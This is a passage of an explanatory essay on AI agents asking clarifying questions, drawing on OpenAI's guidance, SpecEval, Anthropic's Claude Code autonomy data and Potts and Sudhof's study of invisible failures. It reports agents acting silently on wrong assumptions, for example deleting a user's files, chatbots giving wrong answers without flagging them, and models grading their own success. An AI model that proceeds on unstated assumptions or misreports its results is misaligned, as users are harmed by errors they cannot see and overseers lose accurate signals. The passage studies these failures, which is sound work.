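An agent can act on a wrong assumption before the user sees it. OpenAI's example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files. OpenAI wants the model to identify which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask about those where appropriate. If the user's goals remain unclear, an agent should be cautious and limit the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding.

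OpenAI requires the agent and the user to share an understanding of what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. In one example, a user asks an agent to book a business trip from San Francisco to London. The agent replies with a plan that includes a $4,000 budget and the sentence "I'll assume you prefer non-stop", then asks for corrections and permission to start.

This combines a stated assumption with a question. The agent books nothing until the user replies, so ignoring the message does no harm, but a user who replies "Yes, go ahead" without reading the plan could still end up with the wrong flights. OpenAI warns that frequent requests to approve trivial actions could teach people to approve everything automatically.

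In another example, a user asks an agent to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read and delete old promotional emails. The agent offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them, which makes a mistake less harmful because the user can recover any email they wanted. Software often allows reversible actions like this, but a user who takes a tablet can't undo it.

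Users can also supply the missing facts in advance. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, a programming agent, recommends a file called CLAUDE.md that the agent loads at the start of every session. The file should contain information that the agent can't work out from the code. For each line, the guide suggests asking, "Would removing this cause Claude to make mistakes?", which is close to a test for a decisive fact. Anthropic warns that if the file is too long, Claude starts to ignore its instructions.

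A health chatbot could keep a similar note, such as "I take apixaban". This would spare the user from answering the same question every time, but only if they knew to mention apixaban and updated the note when their medicines changed.

### Testing models against their developers' rules

Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, tested whether models follow their own developers' published rules. They used OpenAI's Model Spec from April 2025, Anthropic's constitution from 2023, and a set of rules that Google DeepMind wrote for its research chatbot Sparrow in 2022. The test worked as follows:

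1. GPT-4.1 invented situations that would test a rule, such as a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement.
2. It wrote prompts for each situation, and the researchers kept 20 per rule.
3. Sixteen models replied to the prompts.
4. Three of those models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also acted as judges and decided whether each reply followed the rule.

For the main scores, each company's model judged its own replies against that company's rules. Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%. The researchers chose prompts to produce both good and bad replies, so the scores don't estimate how often the models follow the rules in ordinary use. The companies also had different rules, so a lower score could mean that the rules were harder to follow.

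SpecEval lists "Ask clarifying questions" as a desired behaviour, but its overall scores barely reflect whether models do this. It tests 46 rules from OpenAI's specification with 20 prompts each, so a model that failed every prompt for one rule would lose only about two percentage points overall.

Even a separate score for the clarification rule would be hard to interpret. A model can comply by asking, stating an assumption or making a sensible guess, so one that never asked could still pass. The judge also has to decide when a question is "appropriate", and judges can apply rules too literally. Under one OpenAI rule, models should respond to imminent danger with a disclaimer and generic advice. The judges therefore failed replies that explained how to perform CPR, although Ahmed and colleagues point out that CPR would help prevent the harm. Measuring how often models ask requires dedicated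 tests, and in those tests most models seldom asked unless instructed to.

### When Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026, which Claude sorted by how complex the user's goal was. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

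The next table gives the most common reasons for each kind of stop. Claude also identified these reasons, from samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. The percentages don't add up to 100 because the lists leave out less common reasons.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
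| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of Claude Code's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Some of the others also concerned missing facts. For example, an agent may offer a choice between two approaches because it doesn't know which one the user would prefer. But an agent that needs a password has to stop, whereas one with an unclear request can guess what the user meant and carry on.

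Users most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing context or corrections. In many of these cases, Claude Code had probably gone ahead without something it needed, and the user was watching closely enough to notice. The 32% and the 13% can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of interruptions and the second is a share of Claude Code's own stops.

Anthropic suggests that Claude's higher rate of questions on complex tasks shows some awareness of uncertainty, but adds that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude Code plans the work before doing it, could also affect the rate.

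Users also leave more decisions open in a complex task. If a simple task left one decision open and a complex task left ten, an agent that asked twice as many questions on the complex task would ask about a much smaller share of the open decisions. The records count questions but not open decisions, so they can't show whether Claude Code asks enough.

They also can't show whether the agent asks about the right things. An agent could stop often to ask about file names and never ask whether it may delete the old database. To judge its questions, someone would have to check whether the user's reply changed what the agent did and whether the agent missed a more important question. In Fang and colleagues' coding tests, even the best method produced useful questions less than half the time.

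Asking before irreversible actions, as OpenAI's rules suggest, might take little of the user's time. In a separate sample of 998,481 actions by agents built on Claude, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made these judgements too, viewing each action in isolation. Reversible mistakes can also do a lot of harm if nobody notices them for a month.

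Programming is an unusually favourable setting for an agent that asks questions. Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week using it, according to a separate analysis by Anthropic, so they have time to learn what information to give it. They can also run the code to see whether it works. By contrast, someone with a headache may ask a chatbot one question and never return to the conversation.

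### Failures that users don't mention

Chat records contain many poor answers that the user never complains about. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, studied conversations from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that volunteers let researchers publish in exchange for free access. The March 2026 version of the study covers 168,563 English conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, excluding those that ended in an immediate refusal.

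A Claude model read each conversation and applied whichever of 28 labels fitted, such as "false confidence" or "explicit user correction". It marked 29,640 conversations (18%) as failing to achieve the user's goal. Potts and Sudhof called a failure visible if the conversation also had a label for an open sign of trouble, such as a complaint or a correction. By this definition, 6,582 of the failures were visible and 23,058 (78%) were invisible.

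The 78% figure is partly due to how short the conversations were. In 63.5% of the conversations in the original sample, the user sent only one message, so they had no later message in which to object. Among conversations with more than one user message, 54.7% of failures were invisible, which is a better guide to how often people stay silent when they are still talking to the chatbot.

Users may notice some of the failures that Potts and Sudhof count as invisible. In one conversation, a user asked which American city had the most gun murders in 2019, and ChatGPT answered Baltimore. The user asked for the number of murders, then how many Chicago had, and then again which city had the most. This time ChatGPT answered Chicago. Potts and Sudhof count this failure as invisible because the user never said that the first answer was wrong, but the follow-up questions suggest that the user was checking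 it.

The researchers sorted the invisible failures into eight overlapping types. The most common was "the drift", in which the AI addresses a different but related goal. Another type, "the silent mismatch", is closer to a misread or dropped requirement. But it groups misunderstandings and ignored instructions with factual errors, so we can't infer from its frequency how often a missing fact caused the failure.

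In a follow-up analysis, Claude Opus 4.6 examined 1,038 of the failures for patterns in the AI's behavior. It found that in 79% of them, the AI had answered instead of raising an ambiguity or asking for missing information. In 45%, it judged that the user's request was ambiguous or incomplete and that the AI had gone ahead without acknowledging this.

Potts and Sudhof treat the 79% as a share of all failures, but the sample can't support that because they selected at least 100 conversations of each type, which over-represents rare types. Claude Opus 4.6 also seems to have been too quick to fault the AI for answering instead of clarifying. It did so in 79% of the sample but found the request ambiguous or incomplete in only 45%, so at least a third of the sample was faulted without that finding.

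In one of the paper's own examples, a teacher asked for 75 words of directions for running the first meeting of a group of teachers at their school. ChatGPT gave general advice about welcoming people and agreeing on ground rules, and Claude Opus 4.6 faulted it for not asking about the grade level or subject. The reply exceeded the word limit, which is a clear failure. But the teacher may have wanted only general advice, and the grade level might not change that advice much for a first meeting.

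Claude Opus 4.6 also predicted that 94% of the failures would persist with a more capable model, though for nearly all of these it chose "probably" rather than "definitely". The conversations come from a version of ChatGPT that is more than two years old, and some newer models, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, ask clarifying questions more often.

### Why a missing correction proves little

Developers can't safely treat a lack of corrections as evidence that a model's assumptions are usually right, as the ibuprofen example shows. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask the question and 100 of them take a blood thinner. One model says yes and silently assumes that nobody does. Another says yes and states the assumption. Of the 100 affected users, 50 notice the stated assumption. Of those 50, 25 write back and the other 25 just don't take the ibuprofen.

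| | Silent assumption | Stated assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Users for whom the answer is wrong | 100 | 100 |
| Users who notice | 0 | 50 |
| Users who correct the model | 0 | 25 |
| Users who follow the wrong advice | 100 | 50 |
| Conversations with no correction | 1,000 | 975 |

Stating the assumption halves the number of people who follow the wrong advice, but it makes the records look worse because 25 users now correct the model. A developer trying to minimise corrections would therefore leave the assumption unstated. The answer is still wrong for 75 of the 975 users who don't correct the model (7.7%), compared with 10% of all users who asked, so the lack of a correction is only weak evidence that the model guessed correctly.

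The records also don't show which users were among the 25 who noticed the assumption and rejected the advice and which were among the 50 who followed it, because both groups close the chat without writing anything more. If one of the 50 later has a bleed, the chatbot's developer probably won't find out, although the hospital will know.

How often people interrupt an agent depends on their experience as well as on the agent's mistakes. Anthropic found that people with around ten sessions of Claude Code interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic suggests that beginners have less to interrupt because they tend to approve each action in advance, and that experienced users may be better at recognising when to step in. A lack of interruptions therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent assumed correctly.

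Potts and Sudhof found a similar difference between subjects. Visible failures were unusually common in conversations about software development, where many users are experts and can test the answer. They suggest that subjects with few visible failures may deserve more concern, because users may be unable to see the mistakes. Health is probably one of these subjects for many users, because they can't safely test the advice.

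A fall in corrections could mean that people have stopped checking, so it is more reassuring if a separate measure shows that the work has improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of times people stepped in during a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. That success rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because Claude decided which tasks had succeeded and could miss a wrong assumption that the user had also missed.
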